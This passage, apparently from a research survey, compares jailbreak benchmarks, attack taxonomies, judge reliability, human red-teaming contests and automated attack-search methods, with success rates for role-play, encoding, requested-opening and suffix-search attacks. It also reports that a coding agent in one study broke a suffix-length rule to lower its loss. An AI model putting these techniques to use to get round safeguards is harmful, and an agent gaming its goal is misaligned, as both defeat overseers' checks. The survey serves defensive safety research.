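Most of the experiments described so far tested a few attacks at a time, and each study chose its own targets, requests and judge. A benchmark runs many attacks on the same models and scores every response in the same way, so it should be able to show whether one class of attack works better than another. Lin and colleagues sort attacks by the ability they exploit, but the three large benchmarks in this section each use their own classification instead. The average score for a class therefore depends on which attacks the benchmark puts in it.

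### Sorting by how the prompt is made

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models. They used 160 questions, ten on each of 16 subjects that developers' usage policies restrict. They classify attacks by whether the attack changes the question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new prompt. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) within each class, averaged over the models, before and after the researchers added eight defences at once.

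| Class | Attacks | ASR without added defences | ASR with eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that people wrote and shared online | 3 | 43–62% | 0% |
| Obfuscation, such as codes and translation | 4 | 16–63% | 2–36% |
| Heuristic search, such as mutation | 3 | 58–87% | 0% |
| Search guided by feedback, such as GCG and PAIR | 4 | 45–65% | 2–19% |
| A fine-tuned attacker model | 2 | 34–56% | 0–4% |
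| Changed generation settings | 1 | 68% | no figure |

When the *JailbreakRadar* researchers asked the same questions without any attack, they recorded a success 42% of the time. Many of the questions concern subjects that models discuss freely, such as political campaigning, where plain questions succeeded 86% of the time. On illegal activities, plain questions succeeded 3% of the time and the attacks averaged 42%. The choice of questions can therefore matter more than the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR succeeded 41% of the time in this benchmark, but plain questions succeeded 39% of the time. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, PAIR succeeded only 4% of the time on the same model.

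On Llama 3.1, the attacks averaged 26%, which was worse than asking the questions plainly. The best-known prompts from the internet never worked on it. Chu, Liu and colleagues infer that strongly trained models react to the wording of a known jailbreak as well as to the question inside it, and so refuse questions they would otherwise answer.

The 68% figure for changed generation settings is not comparable with the others. The researchers collected 50 responses to each question for that attack and counted it as a success if any one of them succeeded, but they scored the other attacks on a single response to each candidate prompt. The 68% could therefore come largely from repetition.

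The boundary between heuristic search and search guided by feedback is also doubtful. *JailbreakRadar* defines feedback to include scores as well as gradients, but the most successful attack in the heuristic class, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses a score to decide which changes to keep. The heuristic attacks all start from a known jailbreak template, and this explains the last column of the table better than the classes do. One of the two attacks with a fine-tuned attacker model also starts from a known template, and its success rate fell to zero as well. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, cut the success rate of the random search attack from 87% to 0% by itself.

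The experiment by Chu, Liu and colleagues shows that familiar templates are easy to recognise. Their conclusion that researchers should give heuristic attacks lower priority goes further than the evidence, because the attackers seem to have fitted their prompts to the models and not to the defences. When Boreiko and colleagues required a similar random search to avoid a filter, it found other prompts that worked.

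### Separating the search from the disguise

"Feedback" describes how an attacker finds a prompt, while "obfuscation" describes what the prompt looks like, so one attack can belong to both classes. *Jailbreak Foundry* avoids this problem by giving every attack two labels. The search label records how the attack arrives at a prompt:

- in a single pass
- by sampling many variants
- by working through its own store of strategies without using the target's responses
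- by revising the prompt after each response

The carrier label records how an attack disguises its request: rewording, a story or role, a formal structure such as program code, a puzzle or cipher that the target model has to solve, or a mixture of these. PAIR, which revises its prompt after each response, uses stories or roles.

The project used AI agents to turn papers on 30 attacks into working software, taking an average of 28 minutes per attack. It then compared each rebuilt attack's success rate with the published one, using the original model, requests and judge where possible. The rebuilt attacks' rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the typical difference was about six points.

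The average difference is small partly because the agents got another chance to repair any rebuilt attack that fell more than ten points short of the original, but did not revisit those that scored higher. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, repairs reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these repairs, the overall average would have been one or two points below zero. The software is accurate enough to distinguish an attack that works 90% of the time from one that works 40% of the time, but not to rank two attacks a few points apart.

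The project next ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates on a single model varied widely from one attack to another. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked on it and one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average at 9.1%, but one attack succeeded on 82% of requests.

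Among the carriers, formal structures had the highest average, at 66.0%. Stories and roles averaged 60.1%, and rewording had the lowest average, at 39.3%. Among the search methods, attacks that revise the prompt after each response did best, at 60.3%, and those that work through a store of strategies did worst, at 49.4%.

The two labels are independent in principle, but the 30 attacks do not cover the combinations evenly. All three attacks with formal structures work in a single pass, and five of the six that revise after each response use stories or roles. The averages of 60.3% and 60.1% therefore come partly from the same attacks. To separate the effect of search from the effect of disguise, the project would have to run each disguise with each kind of search. The project also ran each attack with the default settings from that attack's paper, so the search budgets differed.

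Each class contains so few attacks that one method can decide a comparison. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many variants averaged 50.9% and attacks that revise after each response averaged 26.8%, while on GPT-4 the revising attacks averaged higher. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that feedback helps more on some targets than on others. But two of the five sampling attacks are versions of a single method, and they reached 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 24%, so sampling has no advantage there without that method.

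The difference between disguises on GPT-5.1 is more robust. Formal structures averaged 65.2%, compared with 26.0% for puzzles and ciphers. The exceptional method is one of the puzzles and ciphers, so excluding it lowers their average to about 11% and widens the gap.

### Fixed rules for sorting attacks

MLCommons wanted a classification that an outside auditor could check. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set six requirements for such a classification. It should cover only single-prompt attacks, sort them by mechanism, put each prompt in exactly one class, and divide each class by a single criterion. Every class must also contain attacks that someone can run, and the classes together must cover the main kinds of attack.

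By "mechanism", Maple and colleagues mean the way the attacker alters the prompt, not what then happens inside the model. They drafted a classification, placed published attacks in it and revised it until each attack had one place. The result has four families, which divide into eight categories and 17 narrower classes:

- **Perturbation** changes the spelling or wording but keeps the request.
- **Encoding abuse** puts the request in a code or a structured format.
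- **Overt carriers** openly tell the model to ignore its rules or play a part.
- **Composition and ordering** arranges harmless and harmful pieces within one prompt.

Maple and colleagues checked their own framework and eight earlier ones against six requirements, and only theirs met all six. This is unsurprising, since they chose the requirements to suit their benchmark. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a systematization from 2025, met three. The scheme by Peláez-González and colleagues met one, but it is meant to explain why training fails, which does not require putting each prompt in only one class.

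The fixed rules have drawbacks. A prompt that combines techniques goes in the class of its dominant mechanism, and the classification leaves it out if no mechanism dominates, even though many of the strongest attacks are combinations. The classification also excludes attacks that use other languages, although the explanation of the sixth requirement names translation as a strategy to cover.

### Measuring the same request with and without an attack

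*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, applies this classification to eight open-weight systems. The testers sent each system 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using various attacks. Across the 11 attacks in the results, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that the benchmark calls the resilience gap.

Comparing each request with its own plain version avoids the problem that made many success rates in *JailbreakRadar* hard to interpret. But the testers chose requests that most of 12 trial systems handled safely and at least two did not, so the 11.08% does not estimate how often these systems fail on harmful requests in general.

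The largest increase was for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 requests and eight systems, 1.56% is three unsafe responses out of 192. For sexual content, which had the highest rate for plain requests, the rate was slightly lower under attack. According to the benchmark, attacks have the most refusals to overcome on the subjects where models most reliably refuse plain requests.

The three small systems had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five large ones was close to zero. Three large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The testers had used one of the small systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose settings for the attacks and to generate prompts for one attack, so its gap may be too large.

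A system might seem safer under attack for several reasons. It may fail to understand the altered request, or it may answer in a disguised form that the judge fails to decode. It may also recognise the jailbreak and refuse for that reason, as Chu, Liu and colleagues proposed for Llama 3.1. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but applying the same alterations to harmless requests could help. If a cookery assistant normally explains how to make waffles but refuses when a tester puts the question in a well-known jailbreak template, it is reacting to the template.

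Knowing only which of the four families an attack belongs to does little to predict how often it works. Role-play and templates led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, but direct orders to ignore the rules, which belong to the same family, did so at most 14.9% of the time. Within encoding abuse, structured formats reached 32.8%, while codes and unusual characters stayed below 15%. Both categories of perturbation were between 12% and 15%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

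The categories contain few attacks. The 11 attacks cover seven categories, so at least three contain only one. The eighth category, which presents a harmful request in a misleading context, has no result because the judge could not score its only attack reliably.

### Three attacks in every scheme

The table shows how the schemes described so far classify three attacks: PAIR, the hybrid pancake request with a letter code and a requested opening, and a plain request with changed decoding settings.

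| Scheme | PAIR | Coded request with requested opening | Changed decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability exploited (Lin and colleagues) | Model manipulation, apparently by mistake | Three classes at once | Model manipulation |
| How the prompt is made (*JailbreakRadar*) | Feedback | Obfuscation | Generation settings |
| Search label (*Jailbreak Foundry*) | Revision after each response | Single pass | No label fits |
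| Carrier label (*Jailbreak Foundry*) | Story or role | Puzzle or cipher, or a mixture | No label fits |
| How the prompt is altered (MLCommons) | Composition and ordering, or overt carriers | Encoding abuse if the code dominates, otherwise left out | Out of scope |
| Training domain (Peláez-González and colleagues) | Depends on the prompt it writes | Mixed attacks | Mismatched generalization |

Some of these placements come from the sources, and the others are based on each scheme's definitions. *JailbreakRadar* includes a real attack that closely resembles the coded request but uses a standard computer encoding instead of the letter code. The paper lists this attack under obfuscation.

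PAIR is hard to classify even in the scheme with the strictest rules. Under composition and ordering, Maple and colleagues mention automatic searches that refine a prompt's structure, but they also say that a prompt's class should depend only on its observable properties. If PAIR produces a role-play prompt, a reader couldn't tell that a search had produced it, so it would belong with the overt carriers.

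The training-domain scheme has the same difficulty with PAIR for a different reason. Peláez-González and colleagues sort attacks by the gap in safety training they exploit. They picture the training data as overlapping regions. Pretraining text fills the largest region, and the examples that teach a model to be helpful or to avoid harm cover only parts of it. In their account, competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions overlap, and mismatched generalization arises outside both. Poor robustness arises inside the harmful region, where there are too few examples for the model to withstand small changes to a request. PAIR might find a prompt in any of these places.

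Most of the disagreements in the table arise because some schemes classify attacks by how the attacker found the prompt, others by what the prompt looks like, and others by why it works. One attack can have a label of each kind. The more serious conflicts are between schemes that classify attacks on the same basis but still disagree, as Lin and colleagues and Peláez-González and colleagues do about why changed decoding works.

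The choice of scheme also affects each class's average success rate. The real version of the coded request succeeded only 28% of the time in *JailbreakRadar*, which lowers the average for obfuscation. In the training-domain scheme, the same result would instead lower the average for mixed attacks.

### How the judge changes the ranking

The survey by Lin and colleagues lists GCG's success rate on Vicuna as 92% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases and 14% according to a model judge. The gap suggests that GCG often stopped the model from refusing without getting a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues found many such responses when they labelled GCG's results by hand.

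A judge that made the same mistakes on every attack would not change their order. Suppose an attack truly succeeds a fraction $p$ of the time, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of the successes and wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the failures. The measured success rate is then:

$$\text{measured ASR}=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

As long as $m+f$ is less than 1, a higher $p$ gives a higher measured rate. The order can change when $m$ or $f$ differs between attacks, and a difference is likely because attacks fail in different ways. In this invented example, two attacks each get 100 responses from the cookery assistant.

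| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 55 |
| Vague remarks about batter | 80 | 5 |
| Full pancake recipes | 10 | 40 |
| ASR by refusal phrases | 90% | 45% |
| ASR by a judge that looks for a recipe | 10% | 40% |

The phrase rule wrongly passes 80 of A's 90 failures but only 5 of B's 60, so it puts the weaker attack first.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly, Lu and colleagues, is a response to this problem. As *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* explains, its designers argued that a yes-or-no measure can overstate an attack when a response avoids refusing but contains little useful information. StrongREJECT therefore grades whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The grades combine as follows:

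$$\text{score}=(1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the grades for specificity and convincingness, each scaled from 0 to 1. If a full recipe scores 1 and a vague remark with $s=0.1$ and $c=0.3$ scores 0.2, attack A averages 0.26 and attack B averages 0.41, which restores the correct order.

MLCommons also uses two grades but combines them differently. Its judge grades how far a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. For most subjects, the top grade on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that fully endorses a crime without giving any useful detail therefore counts as unsafe, though StrongREJECT would give it a low score for specificity. Success rates from the two benchmarks would measure different things even if both judges were perfect.

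In a comparison with human labels, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have marked at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, even if every one of them was safe. It marked only 18.65% under attack. The responses that people labelled must have been harder to judge, or different in some other way, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the benchmark results.

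The human labels are also limited. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses and agreed closely on which were unsafe (0.88), but one person labelled the remaining 819.

The judge for *JailbreakRadar* seems to have done better. An earlier version of that study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), required a response to pass three checks, including whether it contained the information the attacker wanted. The judge matched the majority view of three people on 94.84% of 640 responses. An error rate of about 5% could not explain a 40-point gap between two attacks unless most of the errors fell on one of them, and the overall figure does not show how the errors were distributed.

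### Differences that hold up across benchmarks

The best-supported finding is that attacks do better when they give the request a new setting or structure than when they change only its surface. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, formal structures and stories did much better on average than rewording. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, role-play and structured formats did more than twice as well as altered spelling, altered wording or codes. The two projects used different judges and requests and mostly different targets, so one faulty judge or set of requests is unlikely to have produced the pattern in both.

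Even this difference is only an average. Formal structures succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, and the role-play prompts in *JailbreakRadar* that worked on older models failed completely on Llama 3.1. A partial exception to the pattern in *JailbreakRadar* is an attack that splits a request into fragments and substitutes harmless-looking synonyms, which succeeded 63% of the time on average, about as often as PAIR.

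Across the benchmarks, the success of attacks using codes also depends heavily on the target model. In *JailbreakRadar*, a standard computer encoding succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and at most 1% on the two Llama 3 models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that its success rates for codes may be low because systems could not read the request, which matches the experiments on capability. A low average success rate for codes therefore does not show that a particular model can resist them.

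The ranking of search methods changes with the benchmark and with whether defences are in place. Attacks that revise their prompts ranked first on average in *Jailbreak Foundry*, but a random search with a template ranked first in *JailbreakRadar*. It lost that position when the researchers added defences.

None of these benchmarks directly tests Lin and colleagues' claim that generalization glide achieves high success rates. The nearest evidence suggests that the class is too mixed for its average success rate to be very informative. Lin and colleagues put ciphers and personas in the same class, but codes were near the bottom in two of the benchmarks and role-play was at the top in one. The average would depend mainly on how many attacks of each kind a benchmark included.

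## Observations of human attackers and deployed systems

Benchmarks measure how often an attack works, but not how often people use it. To find out what people try, researchers have collected prompts from the public, interviewed attackers and run contests. Official testers have also measured how long an expert needs to jailbreak commercial systems.

### Public collections and interviews

*Do Anything Now* (2023) studied jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared. It is named after the well-known DAN prompts, which combine a fictional character with instructions to ignore the rules.

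Collections like this show which techniques spread, but they mostly contain prompts that worked at least once. Suppose 1,000 people each send the cookery assistant a different prompt, and every prompt has a 5% chance of getting a pancake recipe. About 50 people succeed and post their prompts online. Each of these prompts has worked once but would work again only 5% of the time. The number of role-play prompts in a collection therefore depends on how often people try role play, how often it works and how willing they are to share it.

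*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) also started from existing prompts, then asked 92 people with varied expertise to write their own. A study like this can record failed attempts, which people have little reason to post. The researchers used the findings to build a prototype that writes jailbreaks automatically, so an automatic attack can reuse techniques that people already favour.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail. They define this practice, known as red teaming, as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits that relies heavily on teamwork and "an alchemist mindset". The phrase suggests experimenting without a settled theory of why something works. But criminals are unlikely to volunteer for such interviews, so "non-malicious" may not describe attackers in general.

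### A contest with labelled attacks

In the contest reported in *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families and often gave one conversation several labels. The second column of the table lists the closest classes in the survey by Lin and colleagues, based on a comparison of their definitions.

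| Family | Nearest classes | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Instruction indirection, generalization glide | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Completion compliance, instruction indirection | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Instruction indirection | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Generalization glide | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Completion compliance | 198 | 17.2% |
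| Encoding and obfuscation | Generalization glide, instruction indirection | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Generalization glide | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | None | 110 | 6.4% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | Not sorted by family | 51 | 23.5% |

In a goal conflict attack, the attacker gives the model an instruction that competes with refusing, such as starting its reply with a set phrase. In cognitive overload, the attacker hides the request in a complicated task, and in privilege escalation, the attacker claims special access. Data poisoning here means planting misleading examples or escalating gradually within a conversation, not tampering with training data.

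The students used all three classes of attack that work through the prompt. They could not use model manipulation, because they could only send messages. Half of the conversations involved impersonation or fiction, which Lin and colleagues split between two classes, so we cannot tell from these figures which class was most common.

The figures are also weak evidence of which family works best. The roughly 1,200 conversations received 2,296 labels across the seven families, so a typical attack combined about two. The gap between data poisoning and impersonation is small enough to be due to chance. One of the nine tasks, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, which inflates the figures for any technique that students used on it. About half of the successes did not involve harmful content. They came from tasks like this one, or from getting the model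 to reveal a hidden word or parts of the system prompt.

Some combinations succeeded more often than average. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Attacks that combined an imposed opening with other techniques succeeded 31.1% of the time, though with only 19 successes. The automatic triggers had the highest success rate in the table, but the students took them from earlier studies, which had published them because they worked. This gave the triggers an advantage over prompts that students wrote in a two-hour session.

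The researchers also tested whether the scheme helps to detect attacks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks, and it identified 65.9% of them as attacks, or 78.0% when it was also given a description of the seven families. This is a practical reason to classify attacks, but the test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

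### Are human attacks more varied?

Lin and colleagues claim that human attacks are more varied and automatic ones more systematic. The contest only weakly supports the claim about variety. The students used every family of attack, but they often repeated one idea. Role play appeared in 331 combined attacks, and in 240 of those the student asked the model to act as another AI.

If ten testers each try one favourite trick on the cookery assistant, and all ten tricks differ, the group's attacks are varied even though each tester's are not. This variety across the group may be why the human competitors that Nasr and colleagues described found attacks that an automatic search had missed. A program could also try the same ten tricks in order, which would be both varied and systematic, so the two are not opposites.

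Automatic attacks apply a fixed procedure to every request. *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, used an attacker model with no human expert. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the target's responses. The best of these succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, and the highest rate against Fable 5 was 6.1%. Attacks succeeded in every category of harm, usually within the first one or two revisions.

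To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give people and programs the same target and the same budget, then label both sets of attacks under one scheme. The distinction between human and automated attacks is also becoming less clear, because professional red teams now combine the two.

### Larger contests

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, collected 600,000 adversarial prompts, according to *Guarding the Guardrails*. A contest with that many attempts can find attacks that a small team would miss. But a contest that rewards novelty gives entrants a reason to avoid familiar techniques that would work, so the mix of winning entries is a poor guide to what ordinary attackers do.

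The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares each model's resistance to attacks with its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam. The attacks came from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$), which gives little support to the forecast that human attackers will become less effective as targets become more capable. The institute thinks that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

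Developers reuse contest attacks to test new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 1,810 prompt injections selected from Gray Swan's contests earlier that year. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement against known attacks, but Astra came out months after the contests, so the contestants had presumably not adapted their attacks to it. The test doesn't measure how often they would succeed if they could adapt them.

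### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak must work across a range of malicious requests and extract prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. By the 2025 report, the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

Its best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. A UK government press release called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

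Expert time is a measure of search cost, and a single search can be lucky or unlucky. As a simple model, suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the times for the two systems, and let $\rho$ be the true ratio of their average times. The chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is then:

$$\Pr(T_B\ge r\,T_A)=\frac{\rho}{\rho+r}$$

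The observed ratio is about 42. A gap this large in the second system's favour would occur about 2% of the time if the two systems were equally hard ($\rho=1$), and about 11% of the time if the second were five times as hard. The second system was therefore very probably harder to jailbreak, but two searches are too few to show that it was 40 times harder.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes spent on the first system don't include the work of discovering that weakness. If the new attack became public, an expert might also break the second system in minutes until its developer fixed the problem.

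The institute warns that progress has been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others. A single system could be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other subjects. Attackers jailbroke open-weight models quickly, because they can switch off any separate filter and remove the model's refusals. The 40-fold figure comes from one of the best-defended subjects, so it does not represent safeguards in general.

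The time an expert needs for a jailbreak also depends on the whole system, including its filters, and not just on the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An expert might need very different amounts of time to jailbreak the two, even though their capability is identical.

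### What expert time leaves out

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading systems into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and that jailbreaking Grok in its weakest subject cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit for the attacks tried, and a better method could cost less.

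The time to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't measure narrow successes. AI4I's attacks produced 702 harmful responses from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8, all confirmed by a panel of judges. An attacker who needs only one answer may not need a universal jailbreak, but unrelated successes may be of little use for a project with many steps.

A jailbreak can also take a long time to find and still give an attacker nothing useful. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak mainly reflects how easily an attacker can obtain it, and the requirement that a jailbreak be universal partly covers how many tasks it works on.

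Anthropic illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would be severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

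The time needed to find a jailbreak does not show how long it will keep working. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique behind the US government's June directive "in over 99% of cases". A company can make this kind of fix to a system it hosts, but not to open weights that people have already downloaded.

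### Tests that developers publish

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that four outside red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which concern how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. However, the card also reports that OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and that the company then added protections against them.

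The difference may come from the search budget and access to information. One measured part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on one GPU, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The search could also draw on the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see. The outside testers had less information, although they could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. Since the company's own search found some jailbreaks, the testers' failure shows only that jailbreaks were hard to find under those conditions.

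The choice of test prompts can also exaggerate progress. In one test without the extra safeguards that customers face, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology and Astra refused 97.3%. Attacker models had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the older model was almost certain to score low, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra's high score is more meaningful because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of its training data, but the test still does not measure resistance to attacks designed for Astra.

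Companies also decide which tests to publish and how to define a success, and they have a commercial interest in both choices. Public claims by attackers have the opposite bias, since a dramatic jailbreak attracts attention. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Settling such a dispute requires the full conversations and a judge independent of both sides.

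## Predictions the search framing makes, and how they have fared

Lin and colleagues hoped that treating attack writing as a search would help people design new attacks as well as describe old ones. Their survey makes three suggestions that other studies can test:

- Researchers can recombine the goals and operations of existing searches into many new methods.
- Known attack strategies can guide a search into regions it would otherwise miss.
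- Researchers can generalise new strategies from the prompts that searches find.

The survey does not specify what evidence would count against these suggestions. A fair test of the first is whether new combinations outperform the methods they combine. If the second is right, a guided search should find more working prompts than an unguided one with the same search budget. If the third is right, a strategy learned from some requests should help with other requests and other models.

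### Goals against operations

Lin and colleagues list 20 search methods with the goal and operation of each. The grid below arranges the methods by goal and operation, with similar operations grouped together. A method with two operations appears twice.

| Goal | Gradients and related optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Recombination or rule-based mutation | Joining templates | Rewriting by a model |
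|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged success | GBRT | EEE | *empty* | Puzzler, GUARD | GUARD, PAIR, TAP |
| Affirmative opening | Embedding Attack, COLD, PAL, AutoDAN-I | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* |
| Indirect wording | *empty* | *empty* | JADE, AutoDAN-GA, SESAME | Prompt Packer, FuzzLLM, HouYi | AutoDAN-GA, FuzzLLM, SimpleRephrase, CPAD |
| Change of context | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* | GPTFuzzer |
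| The method's own reward | – | TrojLLM | – | – | – |

Eleven of the 20 cells in the first four rows are empty, and some are more promising than others. For example, a reinforcement learning attack could easily use the probability of an affirmative opening as its reward, but a gradient search for indirect wording would first need a differentiable measure of indirectness.

At least one cell is empty only because of how the survey describes AutoDAN-GA. This appears to be the genetic method AutoDAN, which scores prompts by their loss and so belongs in the row for affirmative openings. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, which used a judge's grades, has since filled the empty cell in the top row.

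The grid also lacks whole rows. None of the 20 methods has a goal based on generalization glide, although Lin and colleagues suggest that a search could aim for ciphers or personas. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer methods of roughly this kind. One uses a genetic algorithm to write persona prompts, and the other combines Classical Chinese with a biology-inspired search.

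In both, however, the strategy seems to determine which prompts the search visits, which makes it part of the state space and not the goal. Suppose a tester thinks the cookery assistant might give a pirate its pancake recipe. The tester could reward prompts for sounding like a pirate, or could write every candidate in a pirate's voice and reward only recipes. The first search might find prompts that sound just like a pirate but don't produce the recipe. The framework does not specify which part of a search a strategy should change.

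### An agent that recombines attack algorithms

The largest test of recombination searched over attack algorithms instead of prompts. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents 33 published methods for finding suffixes, the results of each, and a fixed amount of computation per trial. An agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it, and used the result to plan the next one. The candidates in this search are algorithms, the goal is a low token-forcing loss on a few training examples, and the operation is the agent's next revision.

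One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers then ran them on 40 others. In the table, a success means the safeguard let a harmful request through.

| Algorithm | Loss on the training request | Loss on the other requests | ASR on the other requests |
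|---|---|---|---|
| Best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best from the agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best from the agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The published method had the lowest loss on the training request and the highest on the others, so a comparison on that one request would have ranked the algorithms in the wrong order. The researchers chose the best algorithm from each run by its success on the same 40 requests, which probably overstates the agent's performance a little. They also chose the best of 33 published methods, so the comparison is not obviously unfair.

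A second experiment tested the algorithms on a different task. The agent had developed them by making three small open models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

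Most of the improvement came from combining pieces of published methods and adjusting their settings, which is good evidence for the first suggestion. The lowest training loss that Claude Opus 4.6 reached on random strings was 0.12 when it started with all 33 published methods, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection. The agents' few new ideas were mostly ways to escape dead ends, like the one where the greedy search for "Pancakes" stopped at "egg salt".

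But the agents recombined operations while the goal stayed the same, so the experiment does not show that any goal works with any operation. Geisler and colleagues did the reverse, giving GCG a new goal and leaving its operation almost unchanged. Both changes helped, but most combinations of goal and operation remain untested. The algorithms in *Claudini* also require white-box access.

The agents also exploited their own search goal. When one ran out of legitimate improvements, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and started each run from its previous best answer. These changes greatly reduced the training loss but did not help on the held-out requests.

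### Guiding a search with known strategies

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built a search around a grid of known strategies. They first posted the paper in February 2024, two months before the survey, so it tests the second suggestion but does not confirm a forecast. One side of their grid lists kinds of harm and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. The search tries to fill every cell with the most effective prompt it can find:

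$$x^*(z)=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

Here $z$ is a cell, $d(x)$ is the cell that prompt $x$ belongs to, and $f(x)$ measures how effective the prompt is. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for a varied collection of good solutions rather than a single best one.

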